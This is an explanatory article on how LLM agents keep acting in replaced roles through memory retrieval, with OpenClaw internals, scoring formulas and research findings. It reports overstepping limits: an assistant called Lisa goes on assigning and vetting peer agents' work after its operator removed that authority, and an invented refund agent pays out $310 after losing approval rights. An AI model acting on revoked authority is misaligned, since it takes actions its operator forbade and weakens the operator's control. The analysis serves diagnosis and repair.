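# How Outdated Role Descriptions Persist in LLM Agents Through Memory Retrieval

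## What a role description is and how memory brings an old one back

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools and stored state, so it can act over many steps or sessions. The person or company operating the agent usually gives it a role description, a text stating who the agent is, what it is responsible for and what it may do. Operators revise these descriptions as their needs change. Many agents also save records of past work and search them later, and some of those records will quote the old role description or show the agent acting on it. When a search retrieves one of these records, the agent may act in a role that its operator has replaced.

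Billy Martin Jr ran into this with an AI assistant called Lisa. He assigned jobs to Lisa and two Claude agents, and Lisa vetted the results before delivery. Martin wanted more speed and less bureaucracy, so he made the three agents equals. That meant rewriting Lisa's identity files, such as Soul.md, from which an agent's software loads its role description. The new text described Lisa as a peer rather than a manager and barred it from assigning, directing or mandating tasks for the two Claudes. Lisa kept assigning them work and vetting what they produced. When Martin asked why, Lisa replied that it was "based on memory".

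Martin then searched for the old role and found it in several places. The instructions for Lisa's voice calls contained a pasted copy of the old identity document, and the tool registry still listed Lisa as "Standard-Bearer and Orchestrator". More than thirty session files showed Lisa acting as manager, as did its short-term memory cache. The old role also appeared in some old newsletter drafts, where Martin had praised Lisa for vetting the others' work, though nobody had meant the drafts as instructions to an agent. Claude 1 edited 129 files in a single pass. It changed "Standard-Bearer" to "Teammate", changed statements that Lisa vets to say that Billy reviews, and rewrote every line about making sure the Claudes execute. A check afterwards found none of the old wording.

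This is one owner's account, so it is limited evidence on its own. Martin did not run a control in which Lisa had the new identity files and an empty memory, which would have shown whether memory was the cause. Lisa's own explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour without access to the real one. Martin also moved Lisa to a separate messaging channel, away from the Claudes, so even a full recovery would not show which change had worked. The account ends before anyone could tell whether the repair would last.

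### How a role reaches the model

The model inside an agent keeps nothing from one call to the next, which makes Lisa's behaviour less strange than it looks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a list of text items and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that reads a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the list and calls the model again with the full list. When the user writes another message, the harness sends the earlier conversation with it. Codex keeps every request stateless, so each one must include everything the model needs.

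The context is all the text the model receives for one such call. The system prompt contains instructions from the operator or the harness and has a privileged position at the start of the context. Apart from habits from training, an agent has a role only as long as the harness keeps putting that role into the context.

One example is OpenClaw, which Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes as an open-source gateway that connects messaging apps to an AI coding agent. It uses an identity file with the same name as Lisa's. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md holds its name and general character, and AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the harness inserts these files into the context on every turn. The default *SOUL.md template* includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh."

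Everything else the agent carries over comes from its memory store, the records it keeps outside the context and can bring back later. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes these as plain text files and adds that "there is no hidden state". A short file of long-term facts and decisions enters the context at the start of a session. Detailed daily notes mostly stay on disk until the model retrieves them by calling a search tool. Retrieval selects records from the store and inserts them in the context. OpenClaw's search can match by both keyword and meaning, so it can find relevant notes even when the wording differs. If the operator has switched on session indexing, it can also return passages from old conversations.

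According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md is stored in the agent's workspace folder, while the transcripts of those conversations and the memory index are stored in a database outside it. An operator can therefore rewrite all of SOUL.md without changing any transcript of the old role.

The resulting context can contradict itself, which is not unusual. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company's own coding requests sometimes contained several conflicting messages, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The sources included the system prompt, the user's request and skills, which are instruction files that the model loads for particular tasks. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully to do so. An old role description in the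 context can therefore cause trouble, but won't necessarily.

### The failure as a chain of four steps

For an agent to act in a replaced role because of its memory, four things have to happen:

1. **Recording.** While the old role is in force, the agent or its harness saves records that state the role or show the agent acting in it.
2. **Role change.** The operator replaces the role description and leaves those records in place.
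3. **Exposure.** Retrieval selects one of the old records for a later task and inserts it in the context.
4. **Following.** The model acts on the old record, although the current role description is in the context too.

Lisa's files establish that the old role was recorded and that the role later changed. Martin infers that the semantic search then matched each new task to old turns in which Lisa had been the manager, and that Lisa followed those turns. This is plausible, but Martin's account includes no log of what the search returned. Two of the places where the old role remained also fall outside this chain, because a harness normally loads a voice prompt or a tool registry directly, without a search. During voice calls, Lisa may simply have had the old role as its current instructions. In that case the update was unfinished, and the operator can repair it by finding the other copy.

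Exposure and following need separate names because one can happen without the other. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and still act on information that is no longer current. A test of retrieval alone would count that as a success. *Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that actually guides what the agent does. A record can stay in memory for months without ever entering the operative context.

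The share of tasks in which an agent acts on an old role record equals the share in which such a record reaches the context, multiplied by the share of those in which the model follows it. To take invented figures, if retrieval brings back an old record in half of all tasks and the model follows it in a fifth of those, the agent acts on an old role in one task in ten. Deleting old records lowers only the first share, while stating the current role more clearly can lower the second. This calculation excludes cases where an agent oversteps for some other reason. A model may take charge of its peers with no old record in its context, which is why the missing control in Lisa's case matters.

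Acting on the old role description can also create new records that support it. Each time Lisa vetted the Claudes' work after the change, the session could become another record of Lisa vetting, dated later than the new role description. An operator who tried to solve the problem by preferring recent records would then prefer some of the wrong ones.

### Failures that look similar

An agent can depart from its role in several other ways, and the repairs differ.

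A model shows persona drift when it moves away from its assigned character over a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, while other model instances rated how strongly the symptoms showed. The portrayals drifted, and although five prompt-level remedies reduced the drift, none eliminated it. But the description of the student stayed the same throughout, so the models had no earlier role to return to.

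Drift may appear early in a session rather than build up gradually. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of real coding sessions, asked the model side questions at each one (its favourite programming language, for example) and compared the answers with those it gave after meaningless filler of the same length. In the session used to compare 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for keeping the manner of an assistant, and the loss was often present at the earliest point measured. Text from unrelated sessions shifted the models by a comparable amount, so the effect did not depend on that session's particular content. The kind of conversation does seem to matter, though. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found only slight movement away from the default assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but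 much more in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The effect of an outdated role description, by contrast, comes entirely from the content of particular records, so records of managing push the agent towards managing. Starting a new session removes the effects of the last conversation, but a role preserved in the memory store can return in every later session.

A wrong fact about the user is a more similar case. For example, an agent books an aisle seat because of a note from last year, though the user now prefers the window. The four steps are nearly the same, and researchers have tested this kind of case more often than changes of role. AAIF summarises two such benchmarks. STALE contains 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes an earlier memory invalid without openly contradicting it. The strongest model tested, Gemini-3.1-pro, reached 55.2 percent accuracy,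 though newer models may well do better. Models were better at recognising that information was out of date than at acting accordingly. Memora tested four language models and six memory agents and found that they repeatedly reused invalid information.

How much of this carries over to roles depends on the step. Exposure probably carries over well, because a search that ranks records by similarity to the task works the same way for a chain of command as for a seat preference. Following is harder to predict. The current role is usually in the system prompt, which gives it an advantage over a new fact about the user, which may be just one note stored alongside the old one. But a preference is easier to update because it fits on one line. OpenClaw keeps such preferences in a separate file and advises replacing them in place when they change. An old role can't be replaced that way if it is spread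 across thirty transcripts of an agent behaving as a manager, most of which never state the role.

Finally, an agent may lose its role because the role description never reaches the model. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent called "Paul" that began to speak of Paul as someone else, and found that the harness had stopped sending the persona on resumed turns and the model had fallen back on its default assistant identity. Paul needed the missing text restored, whereas Lisa, if Martin's diagnosis is right, needed old text removed.

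### Authority the agent no longer has

Lisa's overreach frustrated Martin and took away some of the speed that the reorganisation was supposed to bring. The same failure would be more serious in an agent whose old role gave it power over money, software or other people's accounts. Suppose an agent could approve refunds until its operator limited it to drafting recommendations. Its memory store still holds months of complaints that ended in approval. When a new complaint comes in, the agent retrieves the most similar cases and approves the refund. The money is paid out only if the operator left the agent with access to the payment tool.

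Rewriting an agent's identity file does not change the hard limits on what the agent can do. Those limits have to come from controls outside the model, such as rules on which tools it may use, human approval of commands, and sandboxing, which confines what the agent's programs can reach. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, in its version of July 2026, calls the safety guardrails in the prompt "advisory, not enforcement". OpenClaw also warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval but "does not enforce policy".

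Tool permissions would not have settled Lisa's case either, because Lisa exercised its authority over the Claudes by sending messages, and peers also have good reasons to message each other. A permission that lets Lisa ask Claude 1 a question also lets it give Claude 1 an order. Unless Claude 1's instructions cover the change in Lisa's role, Claude 1 has no obvious way to tell that Lisa no longer has the authority to give orders.

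Old roles can be too narrow as well as too broad. An agent promoted from reviewing code to merging it may keep asking for approvals it no longer needs, which is a nuisance, but its operator will notice straight away. Excess authority is easier to miss. *Operative Contexts* uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases in which outdated or wrongly scoped information guides an agent's action while the user cannot see it. An operator who suspects this will probably check the identity file first and find it correct. Tallam (2026) notes in *Layered Mutability* that people can read, compare and revert an agent's self-description, but can read its memory without knowing how strongly it will shape later decisions. In a small experiment in that paper, restoring the self-description while keeping the memory did not restore the original behaviour.

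## Where an agent's role is recorded and how old copies multiply

The identity file is the obvious place to change an agent's role, but the role is usually written down elsewhere too. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* sorts stored text by who may write it and when the model receives it. The table sorts the places where a role is commonly recorded in the same way, with OpenClaw's file names where they apply.

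| Form | Who writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Identity file (SOUL.md) | The operator | Every turn |
| Always-loaded memory (MEMORY.md) | A nightly background process, or the agent when a user asks it to remember something | From the start of a session |
| Conversation log | The harness | When a search returns a passage |
| Extracted note (daily notes) | The agent, while it works | When a search returns it, and at the start of some sessions |
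| Summary of a long conversation | The model | At once, in place of the older messages |
| Saved procedure (a skill) | The operator, a plugin's developer or the agent | Its name and location every turn, the full text when the model opens it |
| Tool registry entry | The operator or the tool's developer | Whenever the harness offers the tool |

Editing SOUL.md changes the identity file and nothing else in the table.

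Other products divide the work in similar ways. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model keeps its own notes on patterns, corrections and preferences. Mem0, a memory system for agents, extracts facts from conversations and can keep them for one session, one user or a whole organisation. AAIF, which describes both, warns that an observation can acquire too much authority when a system stores it alongside approved instructions. For example, "Lisa checked the Claudes' drafts last week" is an observation. If a system shortens it to "Lisa checks the Claudes' drafts" and stores it beside the instructions, it reads like a rule. If the whole organisation shares the store, the Claudes could retrieve it too.

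An agent system may also have more than one identity file. A main agent can start sub-agents, temporary helpers that each take on part of a job. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw, sub-agents received AGENTS.md and a file of tool notes, but not SOUL.md. If the role was updated in SOUL.md but AGENTS.md still mentioned the old one, sub-agents would receive only the old role. Operators who run several agents have a set of files for each. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* explains that an edit in one agent's workspace is invisible to the others, and that snapshots include every workspace. Restoring a snapshot from before the role change would therefore bring the old role back everywhere. Caching can also delay an update. Hermes, an agent described in Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, puts SOUL.md in the most stable part of a cached system prompt, so an edit presumably has no effect until Hermes rebuilds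 that prompt.

Starting a new session after changing an agent's role can reload the old role. When a user enters the plain "/new" or "/reset" command, OpenClaw loads the daily notes for today and yesterday. On the day after a role change, yesterday's notes may describe a full day's work in the old role. OpenClaw also advises loading MEMORY.md only in the main private session, not in group chats. If that file still describes the old role, an agent might keep to its new role in a group chat but return to the old one in private.

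Some duties are stored as triggers. If a user tells the agent "when Claude 1 finishes a draft, check it", OpenClaw can save this as a standing intent in a database. The harness compares each incoming message with the intent's keywords and, if they match, inserts the intent into the context. By default, an intent can fire three times and expires after 90 days. Duties tied to a time become scheduled jobs. Both intents and jobs are stored outside the workspace files, so an operator who reads only those files will miss them.

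The tools section of AGENTS.md is only guidance, according to OpenClaw, so an operator who deletes a line about refunds there still has to remove the payment tool separately.

### How one role sentence spreads

Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example works for an online shop. Its operator gives it the first role in March and changes the role on 1 May.

| Date | Where | Text |
|---|---|---|
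| 2 March | SOUL.md | "You approve refunds of up to $200." |
| 9 March | Conversation log | The agent refunds $140 for a late parcel. |
| 9 March | Daily note | "Refunded $140, late parcel, within my limit." |
| 20 March | Summary | "The agent refunds customers for late parcels." |
| 27 March | Reflection | "Complaints end sooner when I refund at once." |
| 31 March | MEMORY.md | "Refund late parcels straight away." |
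| 12 April | Skill | "Late parcel: check tracking, issue refund, tell customer." |
| 1 May | SOUL.md | "You draft refund recommendations for Dana to approve." |
| 4 May | Conversation log | The agent opens the skill and refunds $310. |

The operator replaced one sentence on 1 May and left six records of the old role. None of the six repeats the original sentence, so this agent would pass a check for the old wording like the one Martin ran at the end of his clean-up of Lisa's files. The $200 limit also disappeared from the later records. It last appeared in the daily note, as "my limit", and by April the agent had a procedure with no limit. The refund on 4 May violates both the old role and the new one.

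The first copies come from ordinary logging. Harnesses generally add to logs and notes without rewriting them, to keep agents from editing their own history. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw runs a silent turn in which the agent can save anything important, but only by appending to the daily note. The harness rejects a paragraph copied from the existing note, but it accepts a paraphrase and does not correct what is already there, so "I approve refunds" and "refunds go through me" would both stay. Importing memory from Claude Code, Codex or Hermes also creates copies, which OpenClaw puts in a separate searchable folder, leaving the originals unchanged.

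### Repeated summarising

Each summary can change the meaning of what an agent remembers. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic drift and gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food" and a later one into "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Each version looks like a reasonable summary of the last. The refund limit was lost in the same way, and losing a limit on an agent's authority can do more harm than misstating a food preference.

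They measure drift as the distance between the current memory and a true record of what happened:

δ(M, K) = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the agent's memory after some number of updates and K is the true record. E is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The function sim is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the memory and the record have a similarity of 0.9, the drift is 0.1. Nobody has a perfect record of the truth, so in practice K would be a log of raw observations that the agent can add to but not edit.

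Lam and colleagues propose a framework, SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), that regularly corrects the working memory against this log. If each summary adds an error of at most 0.01, the total could reach 1 after a hundred summaries. Correcting the memory after every ten summaries keeps the total at about 0.1, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. This limit follows almost directly from the assumption that the correction works, and the paper is conceptual, with no experiments to test it.

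Correcting memory against the log would only partly fix an outdated role. It could restore the lost $200 limit, but the log also correctly records that the agent had authority to approve refunds in March. A perfect copy of the old role would have a drift of zero. The formula may also miss small but important changes in wording, since embedding models often give similar results for "may approve refunds" and "may not approve refunds".

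Lam and colleagues treat information that was once true but no longer is as a separate problem, temporal obsolescence. They suggest that a memory should lose weight the longer it goes without being successfully retrieved. An old role record that the agent uses every day would then keep its weight. Their framework also rejects new memories that contradict protected core facts, so it could block a new role if the old one is among those facts. They give the example of a user who changes address, and call distinguishing drift from a real update an open problem.

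Saved procedures can go wrong even when nothing is summarised. The same paper uses "procedural drift" to describe an agent finding a convoluted workaround for a simple task, saving it and continuing to use it. A procedure from an old role may be harder to notice because it still works well, as the refund skill does, even though the agent no longer has the authority to use it.

### Reflections and self-written roles

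A reflection is a lesson that an agent draws from its own work. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes reflections from stored logs by how closely they stay tied to the original events. A stored log corresponds to one sequence of observations and actions. A reflection starts from such a sequence but becomes an independent record once the agent saves it. Some systems also extract general rules, called experience, from many similar sequences. These rules are far shorter than the logs they come from.

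Storing lessons drawn from conversations makes memory more useful but harder to correct. "Complaints end sooner when I refund at once" may be true, but it leaves out that the agent was allowed to issue refunds at the time. The lesson remains even if the operator deletes every conversation from March. AAIF notes more generally that deleting a conversation does not remove what a system has already copied into a profile, a summary or another agent's memory.

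Agents can also write reflections about themselves. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how this changes an agent's description of itself, using a simulation of 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a 50-by-50 grid where water is scarce and agents die without it. Each agent starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One copy of the profile stays fixed, the agent may edit the other, and the model sees both at every step. The agent rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. When the total of the ratings since its last reflection reaches a set threshold, the model receives both profiles and a selection of important memories, and decides whether to revise the editable copy. The prompt states that most reflections change nothing.

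Across nine pilot runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. Of these, 27 (24 percent) were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A second study varied the threshold, with one run of 40 steps at each setting:

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile (of 25) | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
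| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

A lower threshold gives agents more chances to reflect, so more revisions are unsurprising. The content of the revisions is harder to interpret, because Ng and colleagues ran no comparison without assigned characters, and they note that showing two profiles side by side may itself suggest that the agent should have changed. They also measured what agents wrote about themselves, not whether the agents acted that way. In one run, a water trader called Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade.

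MicroVerse shows that an agent with permission to edit its own description can rewrite its role, as an operator can, and that a technical setting partly determines how often it does so. It doesn't measure how often an old role survives a change, because no operator replaced one. The fixed profile keeps the agent from losing track of its original character, but an operator who tried to change the role by editing only the current profile would leave the old role in every context.

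### Promotion to permanent memory

Most notes stay in storage until a search finds them. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes how some move into MEMORY.md, which enters the context without a search. A background process, on by default, runs every night at 3 a.m. It collects candidates from daily notes and conversations, then scores them on six signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| How well the record matched past searches | 0.30 |
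| How often it came up | 0.24 |
| How many different searches found it | 0.15 |
| How recent it is | 0.15 |
| Whether it recurred over several days | 0.10 |
| How many concepts it covers | 0.06 |

A record from an old role can score well here. If it guided months of work, many different searches will have found it on many different days. A note about the new role, written yesterday, is ahead only on recency. Candidates must also meet minimum scores and counts, which the new note may not reach for some time. This problem is predicted from the design, and nobody appears to have tested it with a role change. The new role does have the advantage of being in SOUL.md, whether or not the note meets those minimums.

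After scoring, a model uses the candidates and the current MEMORY.md to decide which candidates to add or merge and which existing entries to replace. If the operator recorded the role change only in SOUL.md, the model may have no newer entry to replace the old one with. Telling the agent about the change in conversation would at least put it where the process could find it.

OpenClaw's safeguards were designed for dangers other than outdated roles. OpenClaw labels each memory by its origin and bars text from web pages and other untrusted sources from entering MEMORY.md, however often a search finds it. This protects against an attacker who plants a false instruction, but records of the old role can pass because that role came from the owner. By default, the process also rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the existing entries. This prevents a faulty model from wiping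 the agent's memory, but it also limits how much of an old role can disappear in one night. If a rewrite fails these checks, OpenClaw adds the new entries beside the old ones instead. An operator can also run a command that feeds old conversations back into the process, which would offer the old role for promotion again after a role change.

As another safeguard, OpenClaw marks text that came from memory and does not extract it again, so a fact recalled a hundred times is stored only once. It does not cover the refund on 4 May. The agent had read an old skill, but the refund was a new event and the message to the customer was new text, so both can enter memory as evidence of what the agent does in May.

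### Why memory is harder to repair than the identity file

Tallam places these problems in a framework of five layers, each of which can change an agent's behaviour:

1. **Pretraining** gives the model its general abilities.
2. **Post-training alignment** shapes its default behaviour, including what it refuses to do.
3. **Self-narrative** covers identity files, role prompts and other descriptions of the agent.
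4. **Memory** covers stored records, retrieval and the rules for deciding what to keep.
5. **Weight-level adaptation** changes the model itself after deployment, for example by training it on its own output.

Rewriting SOUL.md changes only the self-narrative, which Tallam considers easier to inspect and reverse than memory.

Tallam turns this into a score for how hard each layer is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

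The score rises with how often the layer changes (μ) and how strongly it affects behaviour (c), and falls with how easily people can reverse changes (r) and observe them (o). Self-narrative scores 0.02 and memory 0.61. These numbers are illustrative, because Tallam chose the inputs rather than measuring them. Most of the gap comes from the reversibility ratings Tallam chose, 0.95 for self-narrative and 0.35 for memory. With equal reversibility, the two scores would differ by a factor of about two rather than 25.

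The judgement seems reasonable for the refund agent. Its operator can restore any earlier version of SOUL.md exactly, but no earlier version of its memory shows the agent spending March and April drafting recommendations for Dana. The operator could delete everything from those months, but would also lose what the agent had learned about customers, couriers and products. Marking particular records as no longer valid would keep the rest, but someone has to find them first. OpenClaw's plain text files help with that, but a reviewer who reads "Refund late parcels straight away" may take it for shop policy and not see that it came from the agent's old role.

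Tallam may, however, understate how hard the self-narrative is to repair. Restoring a role description is simple only if the operator knows where every copy is. The instructions for Lisa's voice calls were also part of this layer, and Martin first had to discover that they contained the old identity document.

Delay makes the repair harder because restoring an earlier self-description does not undo the memories that the later one shaped. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. An operator who reverses a bad edit after one day has a day's records to check, but after six months may also have to deal with summaries, lessons and procedures built on those records. Tallam therefore recommends setting the review schedule by the deepest layer that is still changing. If an agent updates its permanent memory every night, reviewing it only when someone edits SOUL.md would be too infrequent.

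## How retrieval selects records from an earlier role

In most agents, the model or the harness forms a query, often from the user's latest message. The search scores stored records against the query and inserts the text of the few highest-scoring ones in the context. Very little of a large store reaches the context this way. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational agent that held 675 records and retrieved five at a time.

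In OpenClaw, the model usually starts the search, so it also chooses the wording of the query. According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, the harness also compares incoming messages with short trigger phrases attached to entries in MEMORY.md, and can add up to three matching entries to the context before the model replies. A duty from the old role that is stored in MEMORY.md can therefore return even if the model never searches for it.

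The model may receive a record's text without its date or status. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agent-memory systems, describes default retrieval as ranking records by similarity alone and leaving the timestamp and any mark of revocation in the database. A record such as "The agent refunds customers for late parcels" then looks the same to the model whether the agent wrote it yesterday or in March.

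### What the scores measure

Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25:

BM25(q, r) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. For each word, f is the number of times it occurs in record r, L is the record's length, and A is the average record length. IDF(t) is larger for words that few records contain. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. A record scores well if it is short and repeats the query's rarer words.

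Embedding search compares meanings instead, using the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers, or embeddings, for the query (**q**) and the record (**r**):

sim(q, r) = (**q** · **r**) / (|**q**| × |**r**|)

Many systems combine the two. In June 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* gave embedding similarity a default weight of 0.7 and keywords 0.3.

Neither formula has a term for whether a record is still valid. When an operator replaces a role, the old records keep their wording and embeddings, so they still match the same tasks. Some systems mark replaced records, but this helps only if the search uses the marks.

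Similarity also can't show that one record replaces another. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The two statements differ by one number, while a rephrasing of the first might change every word. In the paper's tests, contradicting updates were on average more similar to the original than rephrasings were. A system that treats very similar records as duplicates could therefore mistake a new role description for a copy of the old one.

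*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search ranks an outdated fact first. The benchmark stores successive versions of 468 real facts, such as the team a cyclist rides for, and tests retrieval of the current one. The top result was out of date for 53.0 percent of questions with cosine similarity and 59.2 percent with BM25. Since the facts had about two versions each, choosing a version at random would have worked about as well. Just after a role change, an agent may have dozens of records of the old role and one of the new, so its searches should return an outdated record first even more often.

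An outdated record can reach the model without ranking first. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a store that did not group versions of a fact under a common key, and 70.3 percent of the contexts built from it contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one. The benchmark deliberately revises 80 percent of its facts, so outdated values would probably appear less often with an ordinary store of personal facts. But a role change can make months of records outdated at once.

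### How use makes an old record recent again

Many memory systems also score recency and importance. The method comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who simulated a village of characters run by a language model. Each agent's memories are ranked by

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between a memory and the agent's current situation. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it creates the memory. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

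Park and colleagues split each village agent's description, including its role, into phrases and store them as the agent's first memories. Retrieval therefore ranks the fact that John Lin keeps a pharmacy against memories of everything he does later.

Because recency counts from the last retrieval, using an old record makes it recent again. Suppose Lisa's harness used this score, with importance divided by ten. These figures are invented:

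| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa manages the Claudes; last retrieved 2 hours ago | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.39 |
| Lisa is now a peer; written a day ago, never retrieved | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.19 |

The old record scores higher even though the new note is more important and much newer. If recency were measured from creation and the old record were 60 days old, its recency would be almost zero and its score would be 1.40, so the new note would score much higher.

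The gap also grows, because the old record's recency goes back to 1 each time the search returns it. If the search does not return the new note for a week, the note's recency falls to 0.43 and its score to 1.73. Importance does not correct this, because the model rates each record once and does not lower the rating when the role changes.

The example leaves out a step in which Park and colleagues rescale each component so that its lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Rescaling can change the result in either direction. For example, if relevance in Lisa's store ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, rescaling would double the old record's relevance advantage, from 0.30 to 0.60.

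Current software uses the same rule. LangChain's *Time-weighted integration* documents a retriever that developers can add to their agents. The retriever scores records by similarity plus recency, and the documentation notes that "frequently accessed objects remain 'fresh'". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends recency scoring partly because it "naturally prefers current truth" when old and new information conflict. But it then describes refreshing a memory's timestamp whenever the agent uses it, which removes that benefit for the records the agent uses most.

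Keeping frequently used records easy to retrieve is useful because an old record may still be needed. A customer's delivery address, for example, may be a year old and still needed every week. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, has two aims for its agent memory: older facts shouldn't outrank fresh ones, and facts that a user often uses shouldn't drop in the ranking. These aims conflict for an old role record in daily use, which should rank lower because of its age but stay high because of its use.

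### Thirty old records and one new note

Lisa had more than thirty session files from its time as manager. Suppose a search returns five records, and the only ones that match the task are thirty from the old role and one note about the new role. If all 31 matched equally well, the new note would appear in about 16 percent of searches (5 in 31). Its chances are worse with the scores above, because an old record of the same importance, retrieved just as recently, needs a relevance only slightly above 0.60 to rank above the new note. Five such records would keep it out of the results.

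In every case, at least four of the five retrieved records describe the old role. Deleting 25 of the 30 old records would not change that, because five old records and one new note would remain to fill the five places. If all six matched equally well, the new note would appear much more often, in 83 percent of searches, but each search would still return at least four records of Lisa as manager. In a real store, records on other subjects may take some of the places, and a minimum score may leave some empty.

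OpenClaw tries to stop near-identical records from filling the results, using a method called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). The search picks results one at a time and deducts points from a candidate that overlaps with those already picked:

MMR = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × overlap

Overlap is the share of distinct words that two passages have in common. An old record with a relevance of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.60 scores 0.38, while a new note with a relevance of 0.50 and an overlap of 0.10 scores 0.32. The new note would score higher only if the old records repeated each other almost word for word, which is unlikely for records of thirty different management sessions.

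In OpenClaw, SOUL.md puts the new role description in the context on every turn, even when records from the old role outrank those from the new one in retrieval. Retrieval determines how many examples of the old role appear alongside that description.

### Tasks that match the old role better

Customers write to the refund agent in the same way after the shop changes the agent's role. A new complaint about a late parcel uses much the same words as the complaints from March, so retrieval returns the March logs, which show the agent paying refunds. If the model writes the query itself, it may search for how it handled late parcels before, which leads to the same logs.

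Wording can strongly affect which version of a fact ranks first, as a variation in StaleBench shows. Murshed gave the subject's full name in the first statement of each fact and a shortened name in later ones, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The questions always used the full name, so they matched the oldest statement. The share of questions for which the current version ranked first fell from 46.4 to 11.1 percent with cosine similarity, and from 40.0 to 6.2 percent with BM25. The test used names of people and organisations, so it doesn't measure how much the wording of duties would affect retrieval. But retrieval should also favour older records when an agent's tasks are still described in the language of its old role.

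A note about a role change often doesn't resemble the tasks it affects. "From 1 May, Dana has final say" doesn't mention parcels, couriers or money, so a complaint is unlikely to retrieve it. Searching more widely may not help. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) replayed long conversation histories through the memory system Mem0 and found 18 memories that the agent needed but Mem0 never returned. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, and some scored far lower on similarity than others, so no simple cut-off would have recovered them. These were ordinary memories from conversations, but a short note about authority has the same problem. The note would be more likely to be retrieved if it were written in the language of the task: "When a customer wants a refund for a late parcel, draft a recommendation for Dana."

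### Corrections the agent never looks for

An agent has little reason to search for a correction if the record in front of it looks complete. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests this situation by giving an agent one-line memories and a limited number of requests to check them against an archive. If a newer record has replaced a memory's source, a request returns both versions. But the memory reads the same whether or not its source has been replaced, so an agent that uses its requests on other memories never sees the correction. The refund agent has no more reason to check "Refund late parcels straight away."

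Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested whether an agent could recognise this danger before searching. They asked each of 148 questions about three versions of a memory store, for a total of 444 cases. For example, a user asks what to expect on their next trip to the Brazil Carnival. In one version the trip is on, in another the user has cancelled it, and in the third the store has no record of it. The question is the same in all three, so its wording can't reveal the answer.

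Mullick and Tüzün asked five models to estimate the probability that a memory store held outdated content relevant to a question. The models saw a summary of the store instead of its contents. The summary gave the number of active, superseded, retracted and expired records, and listed attribute names such as "trip_plan" without their values. A separate list named the attributes with superseded content. The models were compared with a simple lookup that measured the cosine similarity between the question and the names on that list.

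Mullick and Tüzün scored these estimates by the chance that a case with relevant outdated content would receive a higher estimate than a case without it, so guessing scores 0.50. On questions about superseded values, the lookup scored 0.92 and the three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, scored 0.93 to 0.94, with no reliable difference. The superseded lists averaged only 2.6 names. When they padded the lists to 60 names, the lookup fell to 0.74, and Luna and Sol scored 0.13 to 0.14 higher.

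Poor record-keeping lowered the scores of both the models and the lookup. On a larger set of 661 questions, Mullick and Tüzün replaced the accurate summary with one built from labels that the memory system FR-Bank had generated. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, and the lookup's fell from 0.75 to 0.59. An agent is unlikely to notice that its authority has changed if the store never recorded the change.

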